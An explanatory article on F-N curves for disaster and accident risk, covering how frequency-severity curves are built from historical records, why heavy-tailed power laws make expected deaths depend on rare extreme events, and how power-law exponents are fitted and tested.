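# Fitting F-N curves to historical disaster records and the problem of heavy tails

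## What is an F-N curve, and how is one drawn from a disaster record?

An F-N curve is a graph of how often disasters of different sizes happen. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people. Engineers and safety regulators use these curves for dams, railways, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and researchers have drawn similar ones for earthquakes, wars and epidemics. The curve distinguishes a hazard that kills one person every week from one that kills 5,200 people once a century, although both have the same average number of deaths per year. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, traces the best-known example to a petrochemical storage site on soft ground in Tokyo Bay. The owner had to convince a regulator that the design was safe enough, so the project team plotted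 the site's risk beside that of other engineering works around the world.

The frequency F is the product of two quantities, the rate λ at which events happen and the probability that an event, once it happens, kills at least N people:

F(N) = λ × P(an event kills N or more)

*Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) applies the same formula to power cuts, with cost in place of deaths. The electricity company in that paper had 618 events a year, and about one in a hundred exceeded the cost threshold for a large event, so large events had a frequency of 6.18 a year.

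Unlike a probability, a frequency can exceed 1. *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities* (Nishenko and Barton, 1995) estimates that a tornado with ten or more deaths strikes the United States every 0.3 years, or about three times a year. The probability of at least one in a given year is 0.96. For rare events, frequency and probability are nearly equal. A frequency of 0.02 a year corresponds to a yearly probability of 0.0198.

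### Ten invented disasters

Suppose a country suffers ten disasters in 50 years, with 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 45, 80, 150, 400 and 3,000 deaths. To draw the curve, we sort the disasters by death toll and count how many were at least as deadly as each one. We then divide each count by the 50 years.

| Deaths (N) | Events with N or more deaths | F(N), per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.18 |
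| 15 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

The curve also has a value at death tolls that never occurred. Three events killed 100 people or more, so F(100) is 0.06, and one killed 1,000 or more, so F(1,000) is 0.02. Strictly, the graph is a staircase, flat between one event's death toll and the next, and the stretch from 401 to 3,000 deaths depends on a single disaster. The curve stops at 3,000 because the count beyond that is zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. Deadlier disasters could still be possible. If a disaster with 5,000 deaths happened once in 200 years on average, a 50-year record would have a 78% chance of containing none.

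The ten events killed 3,762 people, or about 75 a year. This average equals the area under the F-N curve when both axes are linear. The largest event caused 80% of the deaths, and without it the average would be 15 a year.

Some sources, including TU Delft and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, count the events that kill *more than* N people. Here that would lower the value at 10 deaths from 0.20 to 0.18, a change few readers would notice on the usual axes.

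Those axes are logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal factors: the step from 10 to 100 deaths is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Ordinary axes would squeeze nine of the ten invented disasters into the leftmost seventh of the plot. Logarithmic axes also turn one family of curves into straight lines. If frequency follows a power law, F(N) = C × N^(−α) for some constant C, then taking logarithms gives

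log F = log C − α log N

which is the equation of a line with slope −α. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the frequency by the same factor, 10^α, whether the increase is from 10 to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000. That factor is 10 when α is 1, 100 when α is 2, and only about 3.2 when α is 0.5. In the invented record, going from 10 to 1,000 deaths multiplies N by 100 and divides F by 10, so α comes out at 0.5. (Two points on a staircase are a crude basis for a slope, but enough to show what the number means.)

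### Exponents under other names

The tail exponent α describes the slope of the F-N curve. Many papers instead report the density exponent, which describes how the probability density of event sizes falls with N. The density is the rate at which the cumulative curve drops, and the derivative of N^(−α) is proportional to N^(−α−1), so the density exponent is α + 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, uses a tail index ξ instead. For a power law, ξ is 1/α, so a large ξ means a flat curve.

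*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 for deaths in wars and conflicts. These are density exponents, so subtracting 1 gives an α of 0.54 to 0.64, which corresponds to a ξ of about 1.9 to 1.6. Mistaking 1.6 for α would wrongly imply a finite mean, because a power law without an upper limit has a finite mean only when α is above 1.

The letter used for an exponent does not indicate which convention an author has chosen. Nishenko and Barton call their exponent D, while Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, call theirs μ and put it at about 0.7 for losses in nuclear accidents. Both are slopes of cumulative curves, so neither needs conversion. Histograms can also cause errors, because if the bins all span the same factor, say 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40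 to 80 deaths, the bar heights fall with slope −α rather than −(α + 1).

### Heavy tails that are not power laws

A distribution has a heavy tail if its probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws have heavy tails, and so does the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Only a power law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, and some authors use "fat tail" to mean a power-law tail.

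A log-normal distribution can look like a power law on an F-N curve because it bends so gently that it can seem straight over a factor of ten or more in deaths. For example, if the median is 10 deaths and the standard deviation is one factor of ten, the F-N curve falls by a factor of 3.2 between 10 and 100 deaths, just like a power law with α = 0.5. Over the next three tenfold steps it falls by factors of 7, 17 and 43, while the power law still falls by 3.2 each time. An exponential distribution with a mean of 100 deaths is unlikely to be mistaken for a power law, since its curve falls by a factor of about 8,000 between 100 and 1,000 deaths. Despite its resemblance to a power law, the log-normal has a finite mean however wide its spread (about 142 deaths in this example).

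### How gaps in the record bend the curve

According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, this international disaster database includes an event if it caused at least ten deaths, affected at least 100 people, or led to a call for international assistance or an emergency declaration. The database therefore contains some disasters with fewer than ten deaths but omits others of the same size. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives the example of a village of 90 people that loses nine of them to a lightning strike and copes with help from nearby, which the database would omit. The thresholds of 10 and 100 are arbitrary, as the page points out, but they have little effect on the slope of the curve, because a power law keeps its exponent when its lower part is cut off. However, a curve drawn from such data should begin at 10 deaths, and any total computed from it leaves out the smaller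 disasters.

Under-reporting above the cut-off is more troublesome. Because F(N) counts disasters with N or more deaths, a missing disaster lowers F at every N up to its own death toll but does not change F at higher N. Missing small events therefore make the curve look flatter than it is. Suppose the invented country's record omits five disasters with 10 to 19 deaths each. The true F(10) is then 0.3 instead of 0.2, F(20) is unchanged, and the true slope between 10 and 1,000 deaths is about 0.6 instead of 0.5.

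Nishenko and Barton found this bend at the left end of their earthquake curves for China and Peru. Their curve for US floods also has it, because from 1986 the annual reports of the Army Corps of Engineers itemized deaths only for major floods and combined the rest into a yearly total. The tornado curve stops at ten deaths because ten was the minimum in the catalogue. Nishenko and Barton fitted their lines only to the points above the size at which reporting seemed complete.

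The completeness of a record also changes over time. Large disasters dominate the older decades of EM-DAT, as a chart published by Big Think shows, because small ones went unnoticed and can't now be recovered. Pooling a century of such data and dividing every count by 100 years gives a reasonable frequency for the largest disasters but too low a frequency for the rest. Even a modern national record can have gaps. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists no fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles away from level crossings before 1976, and 14 afterwards. Evans suspects that earlier officials may have recorded the victims as trespassers, and he treats the count for 1967 to 1971 as unknown instead of zero.

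A curve drawn from a long record also averages over changes in the hazard. Evans's main list of train collisions, derailments and overruns has 81 fatal accidents in 53 years, or 1.5 a year. His estimate for 2019 is 0.17 a year, about a ninth of the long-run rate. He found no significant trend in deaths per accident, so on his figures a curve for 2019 would have roughly the same shape as the long-run curve but lie well below it.

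Death tolls are uncertain as well, partly because they depend on which deaths are counted. When an earthquake sets off a landslide, a fire or an epidemic, reports often do not say which event caused which deaths, and Nishenko and Barton counted them all. They divided each toll by the country's population and, where sources disagreed, fitted one line to the lowest estimates and another to the highest. In their table for eight countries, the two slopes differ by at most 0.04. On logarithmic axes, an error in a toll can have little effect on the slope even when it changes the mean a lot. If the largest invented disaster killed 6,000 people instead of 3,000, its point would move right by less than a third of a tenfold step, but the average would rise from 75 deaths a year to 135.

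The next step is to decide what counts as one event. EM-DAT reports impacts per country and per type of hazard, according to its *General Definitions and Concepts*. Its *Frequently asked questions* adds that a disaster that hits several countries appears as several records with the same identifier, so anyone drawing a global curve has to combine them. If the invented disaster with 3,000 deaths had killed 1,000 people in each of three countries, counting each record as a separate event would triple F(1,000) to 0.06 and end the curve at 1,000 deaths instead of 3,000, even though the total number of deaths would be the same.

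Accidents within a single country require similar choices. In 2001 a car left the M62 motorway at Great Heck in Yorkshire and ended up on the railway, where a passenger train hit it and then collided with a freight train; ten people died. Evans classifies the accident as a collision with a road vehicle. His list of train collisions and derailments has five accidents with ten or more deaths, so adding Great Heck would raise F(10) for that list by a fifth. For nuclear power, Sornette and colleagues count three to five core-damage events in history, depending on whether they treat the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one event or three.

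### Curves from risk models

The curves described so far are drawn from past events. The Health and Safety Executive's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a British report on rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001, calls them "empirically based". Analysts compute many other published F-N curves from a model of what could go wrong, which they can do even if no accident has ever happened. TU Delft's worked example has two possible accidents, one with 10 deaths and a yearly probability of 0.01, the other with 100 deaths and a yearly probability of 0.001. Adding the probabilities, starting with the deadliest accident, gives 0.001 for 100 or more deaths and 0.011 for 10 or more. The arithmetic is the same as for a historical record, but the inputs are engineering judgements about scenarios.

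Nuclear engineers produce their inputs by probabilistic safety assessment. They list the failures that could start an accident, follow each one through branching trees of further failures, and estimate the frequency and severity of the outcomes. Sornette and colleagues compared a curve of this type, from the 1970s, with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents between 1952 and 2009, using dollars of damage rather than deaths. For events costing more than a billion dollars, the modelled frequency was about 100 times too low. They attribute the gap to cascades, in which one failure makes the next more likely or more damaging, and say the trees tend to miss these. The comparison calls for some caution because the database covers many kinds of nuclear facility, while the modelled curve describes 100 power reactors. Sornette and colleagues also note that specialists do not regard such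 assessments as estimates of the true total risk.

On British railways the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. The industry's Safety Risk Model covers the causes and consequences of about 130 types of accidental event. For collisions, derailments and overruns, it gave 11.3 deaths a year in 2001 and 2.3 in 2016, while Evans estimated 4.3 and 0.9 from the accident record. The two methods roughly agree for collisions with road vehicles, which are far more frequent and seldom kill more than two people. The model may overestimate deaths from train crashes. But an accident that killed 70 people once every 50 years on average would account for the 2016 gap of 1.4 deaths a year, and a 53-year record has about a one in three chance of containing no such accident.

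## What does a slope flatter than −1 imply about expected deaths?

The hypothetical train crash in the previous section adds 1.4 deaths a year to the railway's expected total, although most years have no such crash. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, call this expected total the potential loss of life. If the slope of the F-N curve is flatter than −1, the largest and rarest events contribute most of it, which makes it hard to estimate from a historical record.

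### The area under the curve

The train crash shows why expected deaths per year equal the area under the F-N curve on linear axes. Its 70 deaths make it count towards F(1), F(2) and every further value up to F(70), but not towards F(71). With a frequency of 0.02 a year, it raises each of those 70 values by 0.02, which adds 1.4 to their sum. Every other possible event likewise adds its death toll times its frequency, so

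expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

On a graph, this sum is the area of a row of columns, each one death wide and F(N) high. In TU Delft's example with two possible accidents, F is 0.011 from 1 to 10 deaths and 0.001 from 11 to 100, so the area is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2 deaths a year. Multiplying each accident's deaths by its probability and adding the results also gives 0.2.

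London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* notes that the usual logarithmic axes make the area under an F-N curve hard to judge by eye. These axes draw the range from 10,000 to 100,000 deaths the same width as the range from 10 to 100. Most of the area may still lie under the part of the curve that is almost at the bottom of the plot.

### Which events supply the deaths

If the curve follows a power law, F(N) = C × N^(−α), we can group the events into tenfold bands of 1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. Events in each band are 10 times as deadly as those in the band below and 10^α times as rare. Each band therefore contributes 10/10^α, or 10^(1−α), times as many expected deaths as the band below. This factor is about 2 at α = 0.7, exactly 1 at α = 1, and about a half at α = 1.3.

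Calculus gives the same answer. The density of events with N deaths is αC × N^(−α−1) a year, and each of them kills N people. Integrating the product from a to b deaths gives the expected deaths per year from events in that range:

C × α/(1 − α) × (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α))

When α is 1, the result is C × ln(b/a) instead. Making a and b ten times larger multiplies the first expression by 10^(1−α) and leaves the second unchanged.

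(A band's contribution differs from the area under the curve between the same two death tolls, because a disaster with 5,000 deaths also raises F between 10 and 100. For a power law the contribution is α times that area in every band, so the ratio between bands is the same either way.)

Suppose a hazard causes one fatal event a year on average, so C is 1. Its event sizes follow a power law from 1 death to an upper limit H of 8 billion, roughly the world's population, with no events beyond the limit. The range contains 9.9 tenfold bands, and the top one runs from 800 million to 8 billion deaths. The last two columns of the table use a different assumption about the limit, explained below.

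| α | Expected deaths per year | Share from the top band | Expected deaths, excess placed at the limit | Share from the top band, excess placed at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2,180 | 50% | 3,115 | 65% |
| 1.0 | 22.8 | 10% | 23.8 | 14% |
| 1.3 | 4.33 | 0.1% | 4.33 | 0.1% |

At α = 0.7, half of the expected deaths come from events that happen about once in 2.1 million years, and another quarter come from the next band down. Only one event in 16,000 kills a million people or more, yet all the other events together account for just 7% of the expected deaths. An expected death toll like this is tail-dominated, meaning that most of it comes from events near the upper limit.

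As long as there is an upper limit, the top band's share falls smoothly as α passes 1, from 23% at α = 0.9 to 3% at α = 1.1. Even with the steeper slope, most deaths still occur in the deadlier events. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* calculates that if American fortunes follow a power law with α = 1.1, the richer half of the people hold about 94% of the money. By the same formula, the deadlier half of disasters would cause about 94% of the deaths.

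The example assumes a power law that holds over nearly ten orders of magnitude, but published fits can cover far less. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) lists a fit for the intensity of wars with a density exponent of 1.7, which corresponds to α = 0.7. The most intense war in that fit is only 182 times as intense as the least. Events become more unequal as a power law covers a wider range, so the result depends on both the slope and the chosen range.

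### What happens at the upper limit

A power law without a limit would assign some frequency to events with more than 8 billion deaths, which the example left out. An analyst could instead assume that these events happen and kill everyone, and so assign their whole frequency to the limit of 8 billion deaths. At α = 0.7 that frequency is once in 8.6 million years, and multiplying it by 8 billion gives 935 deaths a year. The expected total rises from 2,180 to 3,115 deaths a year, and the top band's share rises from 50% to 65%. At α = 1.3 the change is too small to matter.

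The better choice depends on the hazard. An explosion with a fixed amount of energy can reach only so many people, so dropping the excess makes sense. For an infection that would spread until no one was left to infect, placing the excess at the limit seems more natural.

The same multiplication appears in the debate over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* multiplies the probability of that happening by a population of 6 billion. By far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, but a probability of about 1.6 in 10 billion corresponds to one expected death. Under a published safety bound for RHIC, an American collider, expected deaths could be as high as 120 over ten years.

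Without an upper limit, the bands would go on forever. At α = 1.3, each band adds half as much as the one before, and the total converges to 4.33 deaths a year. At α = 1, each band adds another 2.3 deaths a year, and at α = 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one before, so in both cases the total grows without end. A power law without an upper limit therefore has an infinite mean whenever α is 1 or less.

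Any finite list of death tolls has an average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average can differ enormously from one list to the next, so one list's average is a poor guide to another's.

For deaths the mean can't really be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, make the obvious point that no war can kill more people than there are. But a limit makes the mean finite without making it easy to estimate. When α is below 1 and H is large, expected deaths are approximately

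C × α/(1 − α) × H^(1−α)

so the estimate grows with the assumed limit. Suppose that the hazard in the example can kill at most 8 million people, perhaps because it can't spread beyond one country. Expected deaths at α = 0.7 are then 272 a year instead of 2,180. An analyst who raises the limit from 8 million to 8 billion makes the estimate eight times larger without adding a single event to the record. At α = 1 the same change raises expected deaths from 15.9 to 22.8 a year, and at α = 1.3 from 4.30 to 4.33.

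Cirillo and Taleb consider their results robust to this choice. Raising the limit from 7.2 to 9 billion people increases their estimate of the mean death toll of large wars by 9.5%, from 36.9 to 40.4 million. That is close to the increase given by H^(1−α) for their fitted α of about 0.63. But the world's population is unusually well known. For a hazard whose upper limit is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the mean would be uncertain by a factor of about 13 under the same formula and α.

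### Why averages from records are usually too low

The largest event in a record grows quickly with the length of the record. Among n events, we would expect to see about one whose probability of being equalled or exceeded is 1/n. If the smallest possible event has 1 death, that probability is N^(−α), and setting it equal to 1/n gives

typical largest event ≈ n^(1/α)

In *Theory of Financial Risk*, Bouchaud and Potters show that the largest of 10,000 draws from a power law is around 450 when α is 1.5 and around 100 million when α is 0.5. For an exponential distribution, doubling the number of draws adds only a fixed amount to the typical maximum.

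Bouchaud and Potters also use this formula to explain why the mean is infinite. If the mean were a finite number m, the total of n events would be roughly n × m. But when α is below 1, the largest event grows as n^(1/α), which is faster than n, so it would eventually exceed the total of all n events, which is impossible.

In a record of 100 events from the worked example with α = 0.7, the largest event typically has about 720 deaths, and the average is typically a few dozen deaths per event. The true mean is 2,180 deaths per event, and more than 99% of it comes from events larger than any in the record.

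The sample average is unbiased, meaning that the averages from a great many such records would have a mean of 2,180. The mean is that high because about one record in 21,000 contains an event with more than 800 million deaths, which pushes its average above 8 million. Nearly all the other records give an average that is far too low, and someone with only one record almost certainly has one of these.

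An α above 1 makes the mean finite even without an upper limit on deaths, but this only reduces the problem. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) splits the mean of a power law into a visible part, from events up to the largest in the sample, and a hidden part, from anything larger. If the smallest event has 1 death and the largest in the sample has K, the hidden share of the mean is K^(1−α). With 100 events and α = 1.3, the typical maximum is 35 deaths, and about a third of the mean comes from larger events. With 1,000 events, the hidden share is still a fifth. For large wars, where the fitted α is well below 1, Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean, which includes the unseen part of the tail up to the limit, is roughly two to three times the sample average.

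Averages also tend to rise as a record gets longer, which can make an unchanged hazard look as if it is getting worse. At α = 0.7, a record with ten times as many events typically has a total about 27 times as large, so the average per event is about 2.7 times as large.

Rodkin and Pisarenko (2008), in *Damage from natural disasters*, argue that this has happened with earthquakes. Cumulative deaths from 1900 to 1999 grew as time to the power 1.6, and some forecasters had extrapolated such trends to predict that disaster losses would eventually cancel out all economic growth. The number of recorded earthquakes also rose, but only because better record-keeping captured more events with 1 to 10 deaths, which account for less than 0.1% of the deaths. The number of earthquakes with more than 100 deaths did not grow considerably. For the 150 deadliest earthquakes, Rodkin and Pisarenko found α =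 0.71. Under a constant hazard with that α, cumulative deaths should grow as time to the power 1.4. They attribute the difference between 1.4 and 1.6 to scatter. That is plausible, since a single earthquake can shift the total so much, but one century of data is a weak test.

An upper limit eventually ends this growth. Once a record includes many events near the limit, the total rises in proportion to time and the average becomes usable. In the worked example, the typical largest event would reach 8 billion deaths only after about 8.6 million events. If the true limit is much lower, as Rodkin and Pisarenko believe it is for earthquakes, a shorter record is enough.

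### The maximum-to-sum ratio

When α is below 1, the largest event and the total both grow as n^(1/α), where n is the number of events, so the largest event's share of the total does not shrink as the record gets longer. Rodkin and Pisarenko give a rule of thumb that the median total is about 1/(1 − α) times the median largest event. At α = 0.7, the largest event typically accounts for about 30% of all deaths, whether the record has a hundred events or ten thousand. In their data, the earthquakes of 1976 in Tangshan and 2004 off Sumatra together killed about a third as many people as all the earthquakes of the twentieth century.

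Dominance by one event is common among heavy-tailed distributions. Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, describes a class of distributions, including power laws and log-normals, in which, by definition, the probability that a total exceeds some very large number approaches the probability that the largest event alone exceeds it. If a century has an extraordinarily high death toll, the most likely explanation is therefore one extraordinary disaster. A power law with α below 1 differs in that the dominance persists however many events the record contains.

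Analysts can test whether the mean is finite with the maximum-to-sum ratio, which is the death toll of the largest event so far divided by the total so far. They recalculate it after each event and plot it against the number of events. If the mean is finite, the ratio must eventually approach zero, because the total grows in proportion to the number of events and the maximum grows more slowly. If α is below 1 and deaths have no upper limit, the ratio keeps fluctuating and jumps whenever a new record disaster occurs. If the disaster with 3,000 deaths came last in the previous section's invented record of ten, the ratio would rise from 400/762, or 0.52, to 3,000/3,762, or 0.80.

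Cirillo and Taleb made this plot for 565 armed conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The ratio did not settle towards zero, and this was clearest when they rescaled the death tolls to today's world population. They concluded that the data behave as if the mean were infinite, even though the limit on population makes an infinite mean impossible.

The ratio can mislead in a short record. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, re-examined 72 historical epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb had analyzed with the same plot. He simulated sets of 72 events from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, and could not distinguish their ratios from the real one. The simulated ratios decreased but were still well above zero after 72 events, because convergence is very slow when a log-normal is this wide. So a ratio that stays high can't establish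 that α is below 1, but it does show that the sample average still depends heavily on one event, whichever distribution is correct.

### How slope differs from frequency

The slope describes how deaths are divided among large and small events, while the constant C sets how often events happen. Halving C halves expected deaths but leaves each band's share unchanged, so a hazard with a flat curve is not necessarily dangerous.

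Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of nuclear incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, probably because of new safety measures, but the distribution of losses per incident showed no statistically significant change. An incident was therefore about as likely as before to become very expensive. On those figures, expected losses also fell by about 70% and were just as dominated by the tail as before. Regulators can also treat frequency and severity separately when they draw a limit line that an F-N curve should not cross. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* defines such a line by three variables, the first of which is the base point that sets the line's level.

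A steep slope doesn't make a risk small either. With the same limit of 8 billion deaths, a hazard with α = 0.7 that causes a fatal event on average once in 10,000 years has 0.2 expected deaths a year, while a hazard with α = 1.3 that causes 1,000 fatal events a year has about 4,300. The second hazard also causes events with a million or more deaths about 2,500 times as often as the first. If extended past the limit, the two F-N lines would cross at about 460 billion deaths, more than 50 times the number of people alive.

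## How is a power law fitted, and why does the fit become unstable at the extreme tail?

An analyst who has only a disaster record must estimate α from it, and near α = 1 a modest error in α greatly changes the expected number of deaths. For the hazard with one fatal event a year and an upper limit of 8 billion deaths, expected deaths are 2,180 a year at α = 0.7, 79 at α = 0.9 and about 10 at α = 1.1. The ten invented disasters from the first section show how the common methods work and how far their estimates of α differ.

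### A line through the points

The oldest method is to plot the record on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) traces the method to Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century. For the ten disasters, the line has a slope of −0.41, so α is 0.41. The usual formula gives a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 0.008. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 99.7%. By ordinary standards, this is an excellent fit.

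The formula for the standard error assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, but the points on a cumulative curve are not independent. The disaster with 3,000 deaths counts towards F(N) at all ten points, and the one with 400 deaths counts towards nine. If chance adds or removes a large disaster, most of the curve moves. The points therefore lie close to a line in almost any record, but the line differs from one record to the next.

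The formula also assumes that every point is equally uncertain on the logarithmic axis, but a count of ten events is uncertain by about a third and a count of one by about 100%. Least squares gives both the same weight, and the last point has the most influence on the slope because it lies so far to the right.

A fitted line may not describe a valid probability distribution. All ten disasters killed at least 10 people, so F(10) has to be 0.20, but the line passes through 0.188. Clauset and colleagues point out that data from a log-normal distribution can also give a high R², so a high value is poor evidence for a power law. A low R² would be evidence against a power law, but analysts rarely see one.

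Clauset and colleagues tested least-squares fitting on 10,000 values generated from a power law with α = 1.5 (their paper gives the density exponent, 2.5). Fitting the cumulative plot gave 1.487, which is close to the true value but off by more than 40 times the stated error of 0.0003. For whole numbers, such as deaths, the same method gave 1.570 ± 0.006. Fitting lines to histograms of the first data set did much worse, giving 0.39 or 0.19 depending on the bins. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also finds that the common graphical methods give biased exponents, and recommends maximum likelihood instead.

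### Maximum likelihood and the Hill estimator

Maximum likelihood chooses the α that makes the observed death tolls most probable. We first set a threshold u and leave out all smaller events. For a power law above u, the probability density of a death toll x is

(α/u) × (u/x)^(α+1)

Multiplying the densities of all n events gives the likelihood, and its logarithm is

n ln α − α Σ ln(x/u) − Σ ln x

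The last term does not contain α. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives n/α = Σ ln(x/u), so

α = n / Σ ln(x/u), with standard error α/√n

The Hill estimator calculates the exponent α from death tolls x above a threshold u. If these tolls follow a power law, the values of ln(x/u) follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the estimator averages the logarithms and takes the reciprocal.

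With u = 10, the ten logarithms are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10, 1.50, 2.08, 2.71, 3.69 and 5.70. They add up to 18.06, so α is 10/18.06, or 0.55, with a standard error of 0.18. That error is about 22 times the one from the regression formula. The larger error is the credible one because the Cramér–Rao inequality, which Clauset and colleagues cite, sets a minimum for the error of any unbiased estimator, and maximum likelihood reaches that minimum in large samples. A line fitted to the same ten events could not be 22 times as precise.

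The fitted curve is F(N) = 0.2 × (N/10)^(−α). On this curve, events with at least a million deaths occur about once every 2,900 years, but the uncertainty in α makes that figure almost meaningless. If the data follow an exact power law, the distribution of the estimated α is known even for small samples. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.95, which corresponds to average intervals between such events of about 110 to 270,000 years.

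Small samples also bias the estimate upward. Its average is α × n/(n − 1), which is 11% too high for ten events. Replacing n with n − 1 in the numerator removes the bias and gives 0.50 for the invented record. Another correction accounts for deaths being whole numbers. Clauset and colleagues replace u with u − ½, which they find accurate to about 1% when u is at least 6. Here it changes the estimate from 0.55 to 0.54. They suggest a minimum of about 50 events for a reliable exponent, far more than many disaster records have above a sensible threshold.

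### The generalized Pareto distribution

The Hill estimator presupposes a power law. Extreme value theory offers a more general model, based on a theorem named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. Take independent events from the same distribution and look only at the amounts y by which they exceed a threshold u. For nearly all the distributions in common use, as u increases, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution:

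P(excess is more than y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excesses, and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential. If ξ is negative, no event can exceed u by more than β/|ξ|. The pure power law that the Hill estimator assumes is the special case β = u/α. A log-normal distribution has a limiting ξ of zero, although its tail is heavy.

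The theorem concerns the limit, so an analyst cannot use it to determine how high u must be in a particular record. Estimating a second parameter also reduces precision. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the Hill estimator. With 20 events and ξ near 1, these standard errors are about 0.45 and 0.22, respectively.

For the ten disasters, maximum likelihood gives ξ = 2.1 (α = 0.47), and the standard error of ξ is 1.0. If ξ were two standard errors lower, it would be close to zero and the tail would be close to exponential. The table compares the four fits.

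| Fit to the ten disasters | α and standard error | Implied wait for a million-death event |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 0.41 ± 0.008 (by the misleading formula) | 570 years |
| Generalized Pareto | 0.47 ± 0.22 | 1,400 years |
| Hill, corrected for small-sample bias | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 1,500 years |
| Hill | 0.55 ± 0.18 | 2,900 years |

### Choosing a threshold and testing the fit

The invented record starts at 10 deaths because smaller disasters went unrecorded. In real data the power law often begins well above the recording limit, and the analyst has to choose the starting point. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that the range over which a power law holds is usually cut off at both ends, because instruments miss the smallest events and the size of the system limits the largest.

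Many analysts choose the threshold by eye, at the point where the curve begins to look straight or the estimate of α stops changing. Clauset and colleagues instead propose fitting α at each candidate threshold and choosing the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative probabilities in the data and those of the fitted power law. This distance grows when the threshold is low enough to include events that do not follow the power law, or so high that few events remain and chance has a larger effect.

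In a deliberately hard test, where the curve bends only gently at a known threshold of 100, the error in the estimated exponent α grew quickly as the chosen threshold moved below 100 but slowly as it moved above. Recovering the true threshold took about 1,000 events above it. Corral prefers a different rule, which scans many thresholds and takes the lowest one at which the power law still passes a goodness-of-fit test.

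The next step in the Clauset procedure tests whether the power law is a plausible fit. The analyst generates a few thousand artificial records from the fitted power law, refits each one in the same way, and measures the gap between each record and its fitted curve. The p-value is the fraction of artificial records with a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A higher value means only that the data do not rule it out, which is weak evidence when the sample is small. In samples of 100 values or fewer, data from a log-normal or even an exponential distribution typically passed as a power law.

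The last step compares the power law with rival distributions. For each rival, the analyst calculates how probable the data are under the best fit of each distribution and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A positive value favours the power law, and a negative value favours the rival. The analyst then uses a second p-value to judge whether chance alone could have produced the sign.

Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 data sets that others had described as power laws, including blackouts, earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks. They judged the support for a power law "good" in only one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. In ten cases the support was moderate, meaning that the power law fitted well but so did another distribution. Ten more needed a cut-off that bends the curve down at the largest sizes, and three were probably not power laws. In all ten moderate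 cases the log-normal fitted slightly better than the power law, though never significantly. A slightly better fit is expected because the log-normal has one more parameter and, as Corral explains, its tail includes the power law as a limiting case.

### Too few events above the threshold

Suppose that 20 events above the threshold give α = 0.9. The standard error is 0.20, so the estimate is only half a standard error from 1, and the record can't show whether the mean would be finite without an upper limit. Within one standard error of the estimate, expected deaths in the opening example range from about 10 to 2,180 a year. It would take 324 events for 0.9 to be two standard errors below 1. An estimate further from 1 needs fewer events, and 22 are enough for 0.7. The estimate of α = 0.71 from Rodkin and Pisarenko's 150 earthquakes has a standard error of 0.06 if the power law is the right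 model.

The number of events matters even more for the shape of the curve's tail. Geist and Parsons (2014), in *Undersampling power-law size distributions*, generated artificial catalogues of events from a pure power law. Some catalogues contained one or more events that looked too large for the rest of the curve, while in others the tail looked depleted, as if something had prevented the largest events. Both patterns came from the limited length of the catalogues, since the underlying law was the same throughout.

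As a rough check on the size of this effect, suppose the invented record's true α is 0.55. The largest of ten disasters would then have between about 115 and 138,000 deaths in 90% of such records. The F-N curve would seem to bend down sharply if the largest disaster had 115 deaths, but would end in a long flat step if it had 138,000, and many readers would call that disaster an outlier. A country with the first record might credit its regulations, while a country with the second might look for a special cause, although both face the same hazard.

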